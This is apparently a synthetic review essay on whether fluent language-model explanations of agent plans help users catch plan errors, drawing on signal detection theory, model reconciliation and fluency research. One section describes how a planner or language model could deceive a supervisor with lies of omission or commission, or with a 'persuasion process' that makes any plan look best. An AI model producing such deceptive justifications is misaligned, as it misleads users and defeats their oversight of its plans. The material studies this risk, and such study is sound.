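# Fluent Language-Model Plan Explanations and Users' Ability to Catch Plan Errors

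## Plans, explanations and what counts as catching an error

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser, a payment service or a file system, that let it carry out tasks as well as describe them. Because some actions are hard to undo, many agents first show the user a plan, an ordered set of steps meant to reach a goal, and wait for approval. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe this as an increasingly common design in generative AI products. In principle, the plan lets the user check that the system has understood the request and will go about it properly. The plan often comes with a plan explanation, which is text that gives reasons for the steps or for expecting them to work. Language models write such text smoothly and confidently whether or not the plan is sound, so an explanation might help users notice a bad plan, or it might only make them more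 willing to approve any plan. Distinguishing these effects requires terms for describing plan errors and a measure of how well people catch them.

### A plan and its parts

Suppose a woman in Manchester asks an agent to get her to a nine o'clock meeting in Lisbon on Wednesday and home by Thursday night, for at most £700. The agent shows her this plan and asks for approval:

1. Book the Tuesday flight from Manchester that lands in Lisbon at 18:40.
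2. Reserve a hotel room near the meeting for Tuesday and Wednesday night.
3. Book the Thursday flight to Manchester that leaves at 10:15.
4. Add the bookings to her calendar.

An explanation appears below the plan: the early-evening arrival leaves time to rest, and the hotel is a ten-minute walk from the meeting, so she can skip the taxi.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from automated planning in which a planning task consists of an initial state (the facts that hold at the start), a set of goals (the facts that should hold at the end) and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, flying to Lisbon has the preconditions that the traveller is at Manchester airport and holds a ticket and a valid passport.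 Its effects are that she is now in Lisbon and no longer in Manchester. A plan is right if each step's preconditions hold just before that step and all the goals hold after the last one.

A program can check all this mechanically when the task is in a formal language. But the Lisbon request was in ordinary English. Nobody has written down the full initial state, and the message includes only the goals the traveller thought to mention.

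### Kinds of plan error

A plan error is a fault that makes the plan fail, miss part of the request or rest on something false. Most errors are one of four kinds. For a person deciding whether to approve the plan, what matters about each kind is what she would need in order to notice it.

| Kind of error | Visible from the plan and the request | Visible only with further information |
|---|---|---|
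| A step that nobody can carry out | A breakfast in Lisbon ends at 10:00 and the flight home leaves at 10:15 | No Tuesday flight lands at 18:40 |
| A missing step | The plan has a room for Tuesday night and none for Wednesday | Her passport requires a visa, and no step obtains one |
| A wrong detail | The hotel booking starts on Wednesday | The room costs £190 a night, and the plan has £120 |
| A false assumption | Only if the plan or its explanation puts the assumption in words | The meeting has moved to another building; she cannot manage the hotel's stairs |

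Users can catch the errors in the middle column just by reading the plan and the request carefully. To catch most of those in the right-hand column, they need an outside source such as a timetable, a price list or a consulate's website. The explanation can't replace these sources, because claims in it such as "ten minutes on foot" also have to be looked up.

With the stairs, however, the traveller already has the information she needs, which no website has, but nothing on the screen prompts her to compare it with the plan. This is a reason to state the plan's assumptions. Model reconciliation, a method from explainable planning, addresses a related problem by telling users the facts on which their understanding of the task differs from the planner's.

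Some requests have no correct plan. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the cooking and the match both fall in the evening. Any plan that promises all three contains an error, so the correct response is to report the conflict.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts plan errors into six types: misreading the goal, leaving the task incomplete, violating a constraint, faulty logic (which includes missing prerequisites), misusing a tool, and inventing facts. The scheme suits a judge who has a reference solution, but it does not separate errors that a user could spot by reading the plan from errors that she could not. For example, an invented hotel in a list looks just like a real one.

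### Why trust ratings do not measure error detection

Many studies of AI advice ask participants how much they trust the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of taking the advice. Appropriate reliance means taking the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They report that measuring trust does not show whether people do this.

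A trust rating gives one number for right and wrong plans together, so a traveller who approves every plan and one who approves only the sound plans can both give a rating of six out of seven. An explanation might raise the rating whether it improves people's checking or discourages them from checking.

Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust scores correlated moderately with following the AI's recommendation (r = .425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The same scores correlated negatively with using the underlying evidence (r = −.29). If that pattern holds for plans, users who report more trust will tend to make less use of the evidence that would expose a bad plan.

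### Acceptance rates, sensitivity and bias

A better measure uses plans that the experimenter knows to be right or wrong. The correct acceptance rate is the share of right plans that users accept, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong plans that they accept. Researchers call accepting a wrong plan "overreliance".

A measure of how well users catch plan errors needs both the rate at which they accept flawed plans and the rate at which they reject sound ones. A user who rejects every plan has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless as a checker. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests in which people check AI-assisted work must count the true statements they wrongly change as well as the errors they catch, because scoring only the caught errors rewards suspicion.

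Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to the supervision of AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to analyse when people take AI advice. Applied to plans, the picture is as follows. Each plan leaves the user with some impression of soundness. Right plans leave a better impression on average, but impressions vary, and the two groups overlap. The user sets a threshold and approves any plan whose impression clears it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, written c, locates the threshold:

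$$d' = z(\text{correct acceptance rate}) - z(\text{false acceptance rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{correct acceptance rate}) + z(\text{false acceptance rate})\,]$$

The function z gives the point on the bell curve below which a given percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the user accepts right and wrong plans equally often. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting plans in general, and a positive c means the user leans towards rejecting them. The formulas assume that the user's impressions of right plans vary as much as their impressions of wrong plans.

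In a hypothetical example of what the calculation adds, users see 100 correct plans and 100 wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 69 of the correct plans and 31 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 84 of the correct plans and 50 of the wrong ones.

| | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 69% |
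| Plan with explanation | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |

With the explanation, users approve 15 more of the right plans but also 19 more of the wrong ones, and d′ is unchanged. The explanation lowered their threshold for approving a plan without making them better at telling right plans from wrong ones. An evaluation that looked only at the right plans would therefore mistake it for a success. The share of correct decisions hardly changes, so it doesn't reveal the lower threshold either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of evaluations that report accuracy, or agreement with the AI, because they miss shifts in how much evidence people want before they accept. If the explanation had raised correct acceptance to 84% and left false acceptance at 31%, d′ would have risen to about 1.5.

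Published values of d′ call for caution because they depend on how extreme rates are handled and which cases enter the rates. Participants often see only a few items each, and a rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of items, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. As for which cases are included, Berger and colleagues model people who have already made their own judgment before seeing that an AI disagrees, whereas the Lisbon traveller has no other itinerary in mind.

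Rejecting a faulty plan is weak evidence that the user found the fault. She may reject a plan with the wrong dates because she dislikes the hotel, but this would still count as a correct rejection. Asking users to point to the error or repair it is a stricter test.

### False trust and the accuracy of the AI

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a further measure. False trust is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user has judged it right. For plans it is the share of accepted plans that are wrong. It answers a practical question (how much are my approvals worth?), but it mixes the user's judgment with the quality of the AI. If w is the share of plans that are wrong, then

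$$\text{false trust} = \frac{w \times \text{false acceptance rate}}{w \times \text{false acceptance rate} + (1-w) \times \text{correct acceptance rate}}$$

Palod and colleagues measured a correct acceptance rate of about 75% and a false acceptance rate of about 55% when participants read a model's reasoning beside its answer. At these rates, false trust is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.75), or about 42%, when half the items are wrong, but only about 4% when one item in twenty is wrong. Sensitivity (d′) is 0.55 in both settings.

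A low figure may therefore reflect a good model and an inattentive user. If one plan in twenty is wrong, a user who approves every plan unread has a false trust of 5%, barely worse than the 4% of the user who reads them. Palod and colleagues made half of their items wrong because every type of explanation would have seemed to work with a near-perfect AI. This works well for comparing explanations, but their false trust percentages do not apply to a product whose plans are mostly right. The two acceptance rates apply better, though perhaps not perfectly, since people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one.

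False trust, the share of accepted plans that are wrong, can also fall while users accept more wrong plans. If half the plans are wrong, and users go from accepting 50% of correct plans to 75%, and from 40% of wrong plans to 55%, false trust drops from 44% to 42% even though users accept 15 more of every hundred wrong plans.

### How well current models plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, showed that a language model can solve formally specified planning tasks about as well as the best conventional planner. Until recently, the standard finding was that language models could not plan reliably at all. The researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. They checked every answer with a validation program because language models, unlike conventional planners, don't guarantee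 that their plans are valid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, 205 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and none for GPT-3.5. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

Results on newer and messier tasks are uneven. In *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90.9% of a broad set of visual route puzzles. On a harder set, it solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts. Sun and colleagues, who used a language model as judge, found 74.5% of GPT-5's complete plans correct. The most common fault was a violated constraint, which occurred in 16.4% of plans, and misread goals were rare (0.3%). Users can in principle catch a violated constraint by comparing the plan with their request.

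For travel, the closest match to the Lisbon case is *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which scored 15 agents by fixed rules against a synthetic database of flights, hotels, attractions and car rentals. The best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully satisfactory plan on 46.2% of the solvable tasks. It invented nothing on 94.9% of tasks, and its schedule was physically possible on 86.3%. Unlike the weak agents, which failed at everything, it failed mainly on the traveller's unstated needs, such as facilities for an elderly or disabled guest. It met these in full on only 46.3% of the tasks that involved any. *Trip+* (2026) likewise reports that feasible itineraries often do not match what the user wants. *TREK* derives needs from a fixed list for each type of traveller, which simplifies what real people need. Still, the best agent's remaining errors are largely false assumptions about what the user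 wants, which only the user is well placed to notice.

Errors will become rarer as models improve, but whether explanations help overall will still depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one plan in twenty is wrong, and users review 2,000 plans at the rates in the invented case. The explanation leads them to approve 285 more right plans and 19 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit if approving a wrong plan does less than fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true for a calendar entry, but not for a non-refundable flight on the wrong day when rejecting a right plan only means spending a minute asking the agent to try again.

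When errors are rare, people also have few chances to learn from them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants came to rely more on a helpful assistant than on an unhelpful one only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. A traveller who approves a faulty plan may not discover the error until check-in, weeks later.

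## Theory: what explainable planning guarantees, and what a language model's text does not

Explainable planning is a research field that develops methods for computing explanations of plans from a formal model of actions and goals. Its best-known method, model reconciliation, guarantees that every explanation it produces has certain properties. A language model told to "explain briefly" or "list your assumptions" can produce similar-looking text without these guarantees, so even a short and true explanation can make a bad plan look good.

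### Model reconciliation

Older planning systems justified a plan by tracing it through their own model of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues called this a "soliloquy" and argued that it helps only people who know the model well, such as the system's developers. Other users tend to find a plan strange because their beliefs about the task differ from the system's model, so model reconciliation explains those differences instead.

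The formal version has two models, the planner's $M_P$ and the user's $M_U$. Each is a planning task, as before, except that every action now has a cost. A program breaks both models into lists of small facts, such as "the coach takes 90 minutes" or "the train line is open", and compares the lists item by item. An explanation $E$ is a set of changes to the user's list. Each change must add a fact that the planner's model contains or delete one that it lacks, and in this sense every explanation is true.

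The definition in Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, also places two conditions on the plan π:

$$C(\pi, M_P) = C^*(M_P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(\pi, M_U + E) = C^*(M_U + E)$$

C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. So the plan has to be optimal in the planner's model before anyone explains it, and the explanation has to make it optimal in the user's model as well.

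If the plan is the best one in the planner's model, an explanation always exists. As *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) points out, the system can list every difference between the planner's model and the user's. But that list may be very long, and most of it may have nothing to do with the plan, so researchers have looked for shorter explanations.

### The coach to the airport

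Suppose a user asks an agent for the fastest way to the airport, and the agent proposes a coach that takes 90 minutes. She expected to take the direct train, which takes 60. The planner's model contains three facts that hers does not:

- The train line is closed.
- A tram also goes to the airport, in 80 minutes.
- The tram is out of service today.

The user has never heard of the tram, and if she heard of it, she would assume it was running. The table shows how the trip looks to her after she learns each combination of these facts.

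| What the user learns | Fastest trip in her model | Does the coach look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Train, 60 minutes | No |
| Line closed | Coach, 90 minutes | Yes |
| Tram exists | Train, 60 minutes | No |
| Tram out of service | Train, 60 minutes | No |
| Line closed, tram exists | Tram, 80 minutes | No |
| Line closed, tram out of service | Coach, 90 minutes | Yes |
| Tram exists, tram out of service | Train, 60 minutes | No |
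| All three | Coach, 90 minutes | Yes |

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of true changes to the user's model that makes the plan the best one in that model. In this example, it is "the train line is closed". The user needs at least one fact, and neither fact about the tram rules out the train.

This explanation is fragile, though. If she later notices an airport tram on a map, she will think that an 80-minute trip was available and that the coach was a mistake. She may then reject a plan that is right. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, which is the smallest one that no further fact from the planner's model can undo. If Δ is the set of all differences between the two models, it is

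$$\arg\min_{E \subseteq \Delta} |E| \quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi, M_U + E') = C^*(M_U + E') \ \text{ for every } E' \text{ with } E \subseteq E' \subseteq \Delta$$

In the example, this is "the train line is closed and the tram is out of service". Given those two facts, the coach looks best to her whether or not she also knows how long the tram normally takes. (Hearing that the tram is out of service also tells her that there is a tram, but the coach still looks best when she knows all three facts.) This is guaranteed only for facts in the planner's model. If a taxi takes 40 minutes and the planner's model has no taxis, the coach will no longer look best to her once she learns about the taxi.

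The minimal explanation is not always part of the monotonic one. The 2017 paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. To a user who knows none of this, the "tuck" step looks unnecessary. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if she then learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan will seem to lack a step. The monotonic explanation is instead that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

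### How a program finds these explanations

To find a minimal explanation, the program starts with the user's model unchanged, then tries each single change, then each pair, and so on. Each time, it solves the planning task in the resulting model and checks whether the plan is now the best one. In the coach example, the search ends among the single changes, when the program tries "the line is closed".

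The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the other end, with a user who knows everything in the planner's model. The program looks for the largest set of facts that it can safely leave out. Leaving out the closed line makes the train look best again, and leaving out the tram's suspension makes the tram look best, but leaving out the tram's existence changes nothing. So the program can omit only that last fact, and the other two form the explanation. Whenever omitting a set of facts makes another plan look best, the program also rules out every larger set that contains it. This is why it never returns "the line is closed" alone. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible models, and in tests by Chakraborti and colleagues this rule cut the number the program had to examine to between 32 and 128.

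The explanations are much shorter than a full list of differences in some tasks but not in others. The researchers made user models by deleting random parts of the planner's model. In a block-stacking domain with ten differences, minimal explanations had two or three facts and monotonic ones had three to five. In a logistics domain with five differences, both types had four or five facts, so the user had to hear almost all the differences.

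The computation can also be slow. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that the problem itself is hard. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP, because it requires finding a set of changes and checking that no other plan is better under them. A language model writes a short explanation in seconds, so it is presumably not doing this full search on large problems.

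### A true explanation of a worse plan

Now suppose the tram is running. The tram is the fastest trip, at 80 minutes, and an agent that proposes the coach has missed part of the request. The agent writes under its plan, "The train line is closed."

That sentence is true, very short, and answers the user's only objection. She still doesn't know about the tram, so the coach now looks best to her and she approves a plan that contains an error. A fact-checker checking each sentence of the explanation would find nothing wrong.

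Model reconciliation rules this case out because it requires the plan to already be the best one in the planner's own model. The coach takes 90 minutes in that model and the tram takes 80, so the condition fails and the system has nothing to explain. Neither the truth requirement nor the preference for short explanations excludes the case.

Monotonicity would also rule it out. A monotonic explanation must still hold once the user knows everything in the planner's model, including that the tram is running, and no explanation of the coach does. The definitions imply that a plan has a monotonic explanation exactly when it is the best plan in the planner's model. Requiring a reason to hold for someone who knew everything the system knows is therefore much stricter than requiring it to be true.

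Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, reach a similar result through logic. They represent the agent's and the user's models as sets of statements, and define an explanation only for claims that follow from the agent's set. They note that in planning, the whole supporting argument may have to come from the agent's statements. This requirement rules out any argument that uses a user's mistake as a premise. For example, "the coach is best" follows from the closed line only with the user's mistaken premise that there is no tram, which the agent's statements contradict.

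### What an instruction to a language model leaves open

The formal method guarantees that an explanation is true to the planner's model, that it is sufficient to show the user why the plan is best, and that no smaller explanation would do. An instruction in a language model's prompt does not guarantee any of these properties. The table gives examples of how each could fail for the coach plan. Experiments are needed to measure how often such failures occur.

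| Guarantee | Failure after "be brief" | Failure after "list your assumptions" |
|---|---|---|
| True to the model | "The tram is out of service", when it is running | The list gives "seats are available" as a known fact, though nobody has checked |
| Sufficient | "The coach is comfortable and leaves from the centre", with no word about the train | The list omits that the coach must be running on a public holiday |
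| Minimal | One short sentence about something the user already knew | Ten items, nine of which make no difference to the plan |

A minimal explanation contains the fewest facts that settle the matter for a particular user, so finding one requires estimating what that user already believes. A language model told to be brief only has to use few words, so it can leave out any fact, including the decisive one.

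The deeper problem is that nothing ensures a language model's explanation matches a planning model. A planner has a list of facts separate from its explanation, so a program can check each sentence against the list. An agent that has looked up a timetable has something similar for part of the task, but it can still make claims that go beyond the timetable. The explanation also need not report how the agent chose the plan. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that language models can give explanations that demonstrably differ from how they reached their decisions. More capable models will probably give true and relevant reasons more often, but the user still can't tell which explanations are the exceptions.

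A sound method cannot explain a plan that is invalid in its model, so a missing explanation is a warning. A language model can write an explanation for any plan. It may sometimes respond that it can't justify a plan, but an instruction to explain the plan makes this less likely. If every plan comes with reasons, only the content of those reasons can help a user tell right plans from wrong ones.

### Deliberately false explanations

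The researchers who developed model reconciliation recognized early that it could be used to deceive. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote in 2017 that without the truth requirement, a planner could generate explanations that are false according to its own model. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, showed how this would work.

In their example, a supervisor asks a robot inside a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot sends a plan with a long detour, although the supervisor's blueprint shows a direct route through a door. The detour is the best route, but the supervisor has to hear about rubble in two places to see why. A single false statement would also convince the supervisor. The robot could deny that the door exists, which they call a lie of omission because it removes something from the robot's model. Or it could report rubble in front of the door,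 which they call a lie of commission because it adds something. Either lie is shorter than the shortest true explanation. So a system that looks for short explanations that satisfy the user, and isn't required to tell the truth, will sometimes choose a lie.

The plan in this story is at least a good one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop that condition too, and call the result a persuasion process. This process takes the user's model and a plan, and returns any model in which the plan looks best. Its definition no longer includes the planner's own model.

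A language model instructed to justify a finished plan is closer to this than to model reconciliation. The language model is not searching for whatever would persuade the user, and much of what it writes is true, but both cases lack the same constraints.

Such lies are unlikely in a conventional planner for two reasons. First, searching for a lie takes more computation. A truthful search only has to consider combinations of real differences, of which the coach example has eight, while a search that may alter anything has to consider combinations of all the facts in both models. Second, Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that a developer would have to program the deception on purpose, apart from the omissions that come with keeping explanations short.

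Neither obstacle applies to language models. A false sentence takes no more effort to generate than a true one, and a model can produce one without anyone intending it. *How to Catch an AI Liar* uses "lie" only when the speaker knows the right answer, and treats many other false statements by language models as honest mistakes. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but either kind of false statement can make a traveller miss her flight. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) even suggest language models as a tool for planners that need to invent believable facts.

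Minimal explanations are mildly deceptive because they leave some of the user's misconceptions in place, even ones already identified. In the pool example, the supervisor later learns that a wall has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come through the gap. The robot then has to add that rubble blocks that way too. Likewise, a user who hears only that the train line is closed, and not that the tram is out too, may take the coach again next week, when the tram is back and would be faster.

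People may not object much to explanations that are true but had no part in the decision. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) gave 147 online participants versions of the rescue scenario. In one question, a teammate justifies a route with an accurate general statement that played no role in choosing it. When both teammates were human, more than half of participants approved and only 15% objected. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. Participants judged what was acceptable in a thought experiment and did not have to judge whether a plan was correct.

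### Where the formal method falls short

Model reconciliation aims to make the user accept the plan. By definition, it succeeds when she can no longer think of a better one, a property Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the basis of persuasion. The method treats her disagreement as a gap in her knowledge. This is harmless if the planner's model is right, because every plan she comes to accept is a good one. But if the model is wrong, the explanation can lead her to drop a valid objection.

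Suppose engineers repaired the tram overnight and the planner is using yesterday's data. It will propose the coach and explain that the line is closed and the tram is out of service. This explanation meets every formal requirement, but the plan is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the planner's model need not match reality and that the planner can explain only in terms of what its model contains.

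Even then, the explanation names two facts on which the choice of the coach depends, and the user can look up both. "The coach is the most convenient option" gives her no fact to check. The 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes RADAR, a decision-support system that lets users correct such facts. In a firefighting exercise, RADAR explains its plan by stating that someone must alert the fire chief before sending out either large engines or rescuers. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines, so RADAR corrects its model and makes a new plan. The explanation helps an expert find an error here because the system allows for the possibility that she is right.

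This only works for facts on which the user's and the planner's models differ. If both assume that the coach runs on a public holiday, the explanation will not mention it. This is a serious gap for catching plan errors, since people are least likely to check what they already believe. The experiments on minimal and planner-computed explanations test how well users do with such explanations.

The method also assumes that the user plans as well as the planner does. "The line is closed" explains why the plan uses the coach only if she can work out that the coach is the next best option. She can do that easily with three ways to reach an airport, but not with hundreds of combinations of flights and hotels.

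The system also has to know what she believes, but $M_U$ is only the planner's estimate and may be wrong. Later versions of the method look for explanations that work for several possible user models at once, or ask the user questions to narrow them down. Another approach drops the explicit user model and learns from data which information makes a plan seem sensible to people. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) warn in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that such explanations may no longer be true, "but rather be whatever users find to be satisfying".

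### Plans that are valid only under assumptions

So far, every fact has been either true or false in the planner's model. But an agent that books trips is usually missing many facts, and planning researchers have ways to describe plans for this situation. Let K be what the planner knows. Many initial states may be compatible with K, one for each way the unknown facts could turn out. A conformant plan reaches the goal from every one of these states. A contingent plan includes steps that find out unknown facts, such as "check whether the tram is running, and take the coach if it isn't".

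A plan that is neither of these may still work if certain unknown facts turn out well. It is valid under a set of assumptions A if

$$\pi \text{ reaches the goal from every initial state compatible with both } K \text{ and } A$$

Suppose the planner has the information that the train line is closed, along with the normal timetables for the coach and the tram. It has no information on whether the coach is running today, whether the coach has seats left, or whether the tram is running. The coach plan gets the user to the airport in two of the eight possible situations, so it is valid under the assumptions that the coach is running and has seats. It is the fastest option in only one of those two, so it is best under the further assumption that the tram is not running. The assumptions about the coach deserve more attention, because she may miss her flight if either is false, whereas she loses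 ten minutes if the one about the tram is false.

A plan that is valid under its assumptions can still be wrong, because the assumptions may be false. Stating them replaces the question "will this plan work?" with smaller ones that the user may be able to answer, such as "is the coach running today?" This helps only if the assumptions are specific, since any plan is valid under the assumption that nothing goes wrong. An assumption that contradicts what the planner knows is worse, because no possible situation fits both and every plan then counts as valid.

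With a formal model, a program can check a list of assumptions by testing whether the plan works in every situation the list allows, then removing the assumptions one at a time to see whether the plan still works without them. A language model that is only told to list its assumptions need not run either test, so its list may omit the most important assumption.

When a planning task has no solution, a program can look for changes to the starting facts that would make it solvable and present them as the reason no plan exists, as Chakraborti and colleagues describe. Planning researchers call such a set of changes an excuse. For the parent whose cooking clashes with the children's match, an excuse might be that dinner is already in the fridge. An agent that writes a plan for all three activities anyway has assumed some such change without saying so. If the agent stated that assumption, the parent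 could reject it at once.

The formal check covers only the facts that someone has put into the planning model. The traveller in Lisbon cannot manage the hotel's stairs, but if the planning model has no entry for stairs, they do not count as an unknown fact, and the check will pass a list of assumptions that omits them. A language model is not limited to a fixed list of facts and may well write "this assumes you can manage stairs", because people often mention stairs when they discuss hotels. This is an advantage over a conventional planner, especially as the remaining errors in the best agents' travel plans largely concern needs that the traveller never stated. But nothing ensures that the language model will mention stairs for this traveller, and a list that omits them can look just as thorough.

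## Theory: why well-written text may raise acceptance

A user may accept a plan more readily when its explanation reads well, even if a clumsier explanation gives the same facts. Ghosh and colleagues warn of this for plans that look coherent and plausible. The three main theories of why this might happen are that readers take ease of reading as a sign of truth, that they find checking more trouble than it is worth, and that developers trained the model on human approval, which rewards convincing text. These theories predict different effects on how well users catch plan errors.

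### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

Processing fluency is how easy or hard it feels to perceive, recall or judge something. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* separates perceptual fluency, such as how easily a reader recognises the words on a page, from conceptual fluency, which concerns their meaning. Language models mostly affect conceptual fluency, by writing clear, well-connected sentences.

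Much of the evidence concerns simpler features. In an experiment described in *Processing of veracity cues*, Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on a white background and some in yellow, which is harder to read. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance, but judged the black ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer, and *Is it all about the feeling?* reports more than 50 replications of that effect since 1977.

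If plans work the same way, a more fluent explanation will make users more likely to accept both right and wrong plans, shifting response bias towards approval without changing sensitivity. But a plan is much longer than a single statement, and the user has a stake in whether it works. Other cues can also outweigh fluency. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged truth by whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson. Adding pictures, which should have made the statements easier to process, made no difference. A user who already has a firm opinion of her agent may likewise pay little attention to how well it writes.

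It is also unclear whether easy text makes people read less carefully. When researchers asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, people who saw the question in a hard-to-read font noticed more often that it should have been Noah. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* cites this result and a contrasting one, in which people who saw an easy-to-read health infographic were better at identifying false health news than people who read an ordinary news story. The infographic may have left them more attention for the content. So a polished paragraph might lead a traveller to miss a hotel booking that starts on the wrong day, while a clear list of dates might help her spot it.

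### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also lead readers to overestimate how well they understand the plan. Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the items.

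People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their understanding of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A plan is a procedure, so the Lisbon traveller probably has a fair idea of whether she understands four bookings. The illusion should be stronger when the explanation describes a mechanism, such as why moving a company's database in a certain order will not lose any data.

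Rozenblit and Keil mainly measured what people thought they already knew, whereas a user judging a plan has just read an explanation of it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch an explanation are especially prone to the illusion of understanding, because they mistake understanding what they see for understanding its cause. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, suggests that the illusion could grow when a source seems authoritative or a shallow explanation seems deep. This is plausible for language models, but the essay does not measure it.

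The illusion of explanatory depth replicates well, but its cause is in dispute. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it in three preregistered experiments. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for those they had not. Trying to explain something may therefore lower people's confidence in general, without showing them a particular gap in their understanding. If so, asking users to explain a plan in their own words could make them more suspicious of every plan without helping them find the faulty step.

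### The cost of checking

The second theory treats acceptance as a choice about effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking the AI's answer, doing the task themselves, or simply accepting the answer. A simplified version for plans is that checking pays when

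$$w \times q \times h > k$$

As before, w is the share of plans that are wrong, q is the chance that a check finds the error, h is the harm prevented by finding it, and k is the cost of the check. If one plan in twenty is wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and an error costs £200, then checking saves £8 per plan on average. That justifies a few minutes of reading but perhaps not half an hour of checking timetables. An explanation helps if it lowers k or raises q. But if its polish makes the user think errors are rarer than they are, she will check too little.

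Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments with 731 participants. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Participants' accuracy rose too, which suggests that they were not just rejecting more suggestions, since most were right.

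The same path written out as "left, up, right" and so on did no better than a bare suggestion on mazes of any size. Participants had to trace the words onto the maze, which took effort. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

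A language model's plan explanation is usually more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the user has to match each sentence to a step and then to the world. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so the explanation always contained visible evidence of the error. An explanation that mentions an invented flight may contain no evidence that the flight doesn't exist.

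*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from published experiments to see whether people working with the AI did better than either could alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw only its answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and "allows verification" leaves room for judgment.

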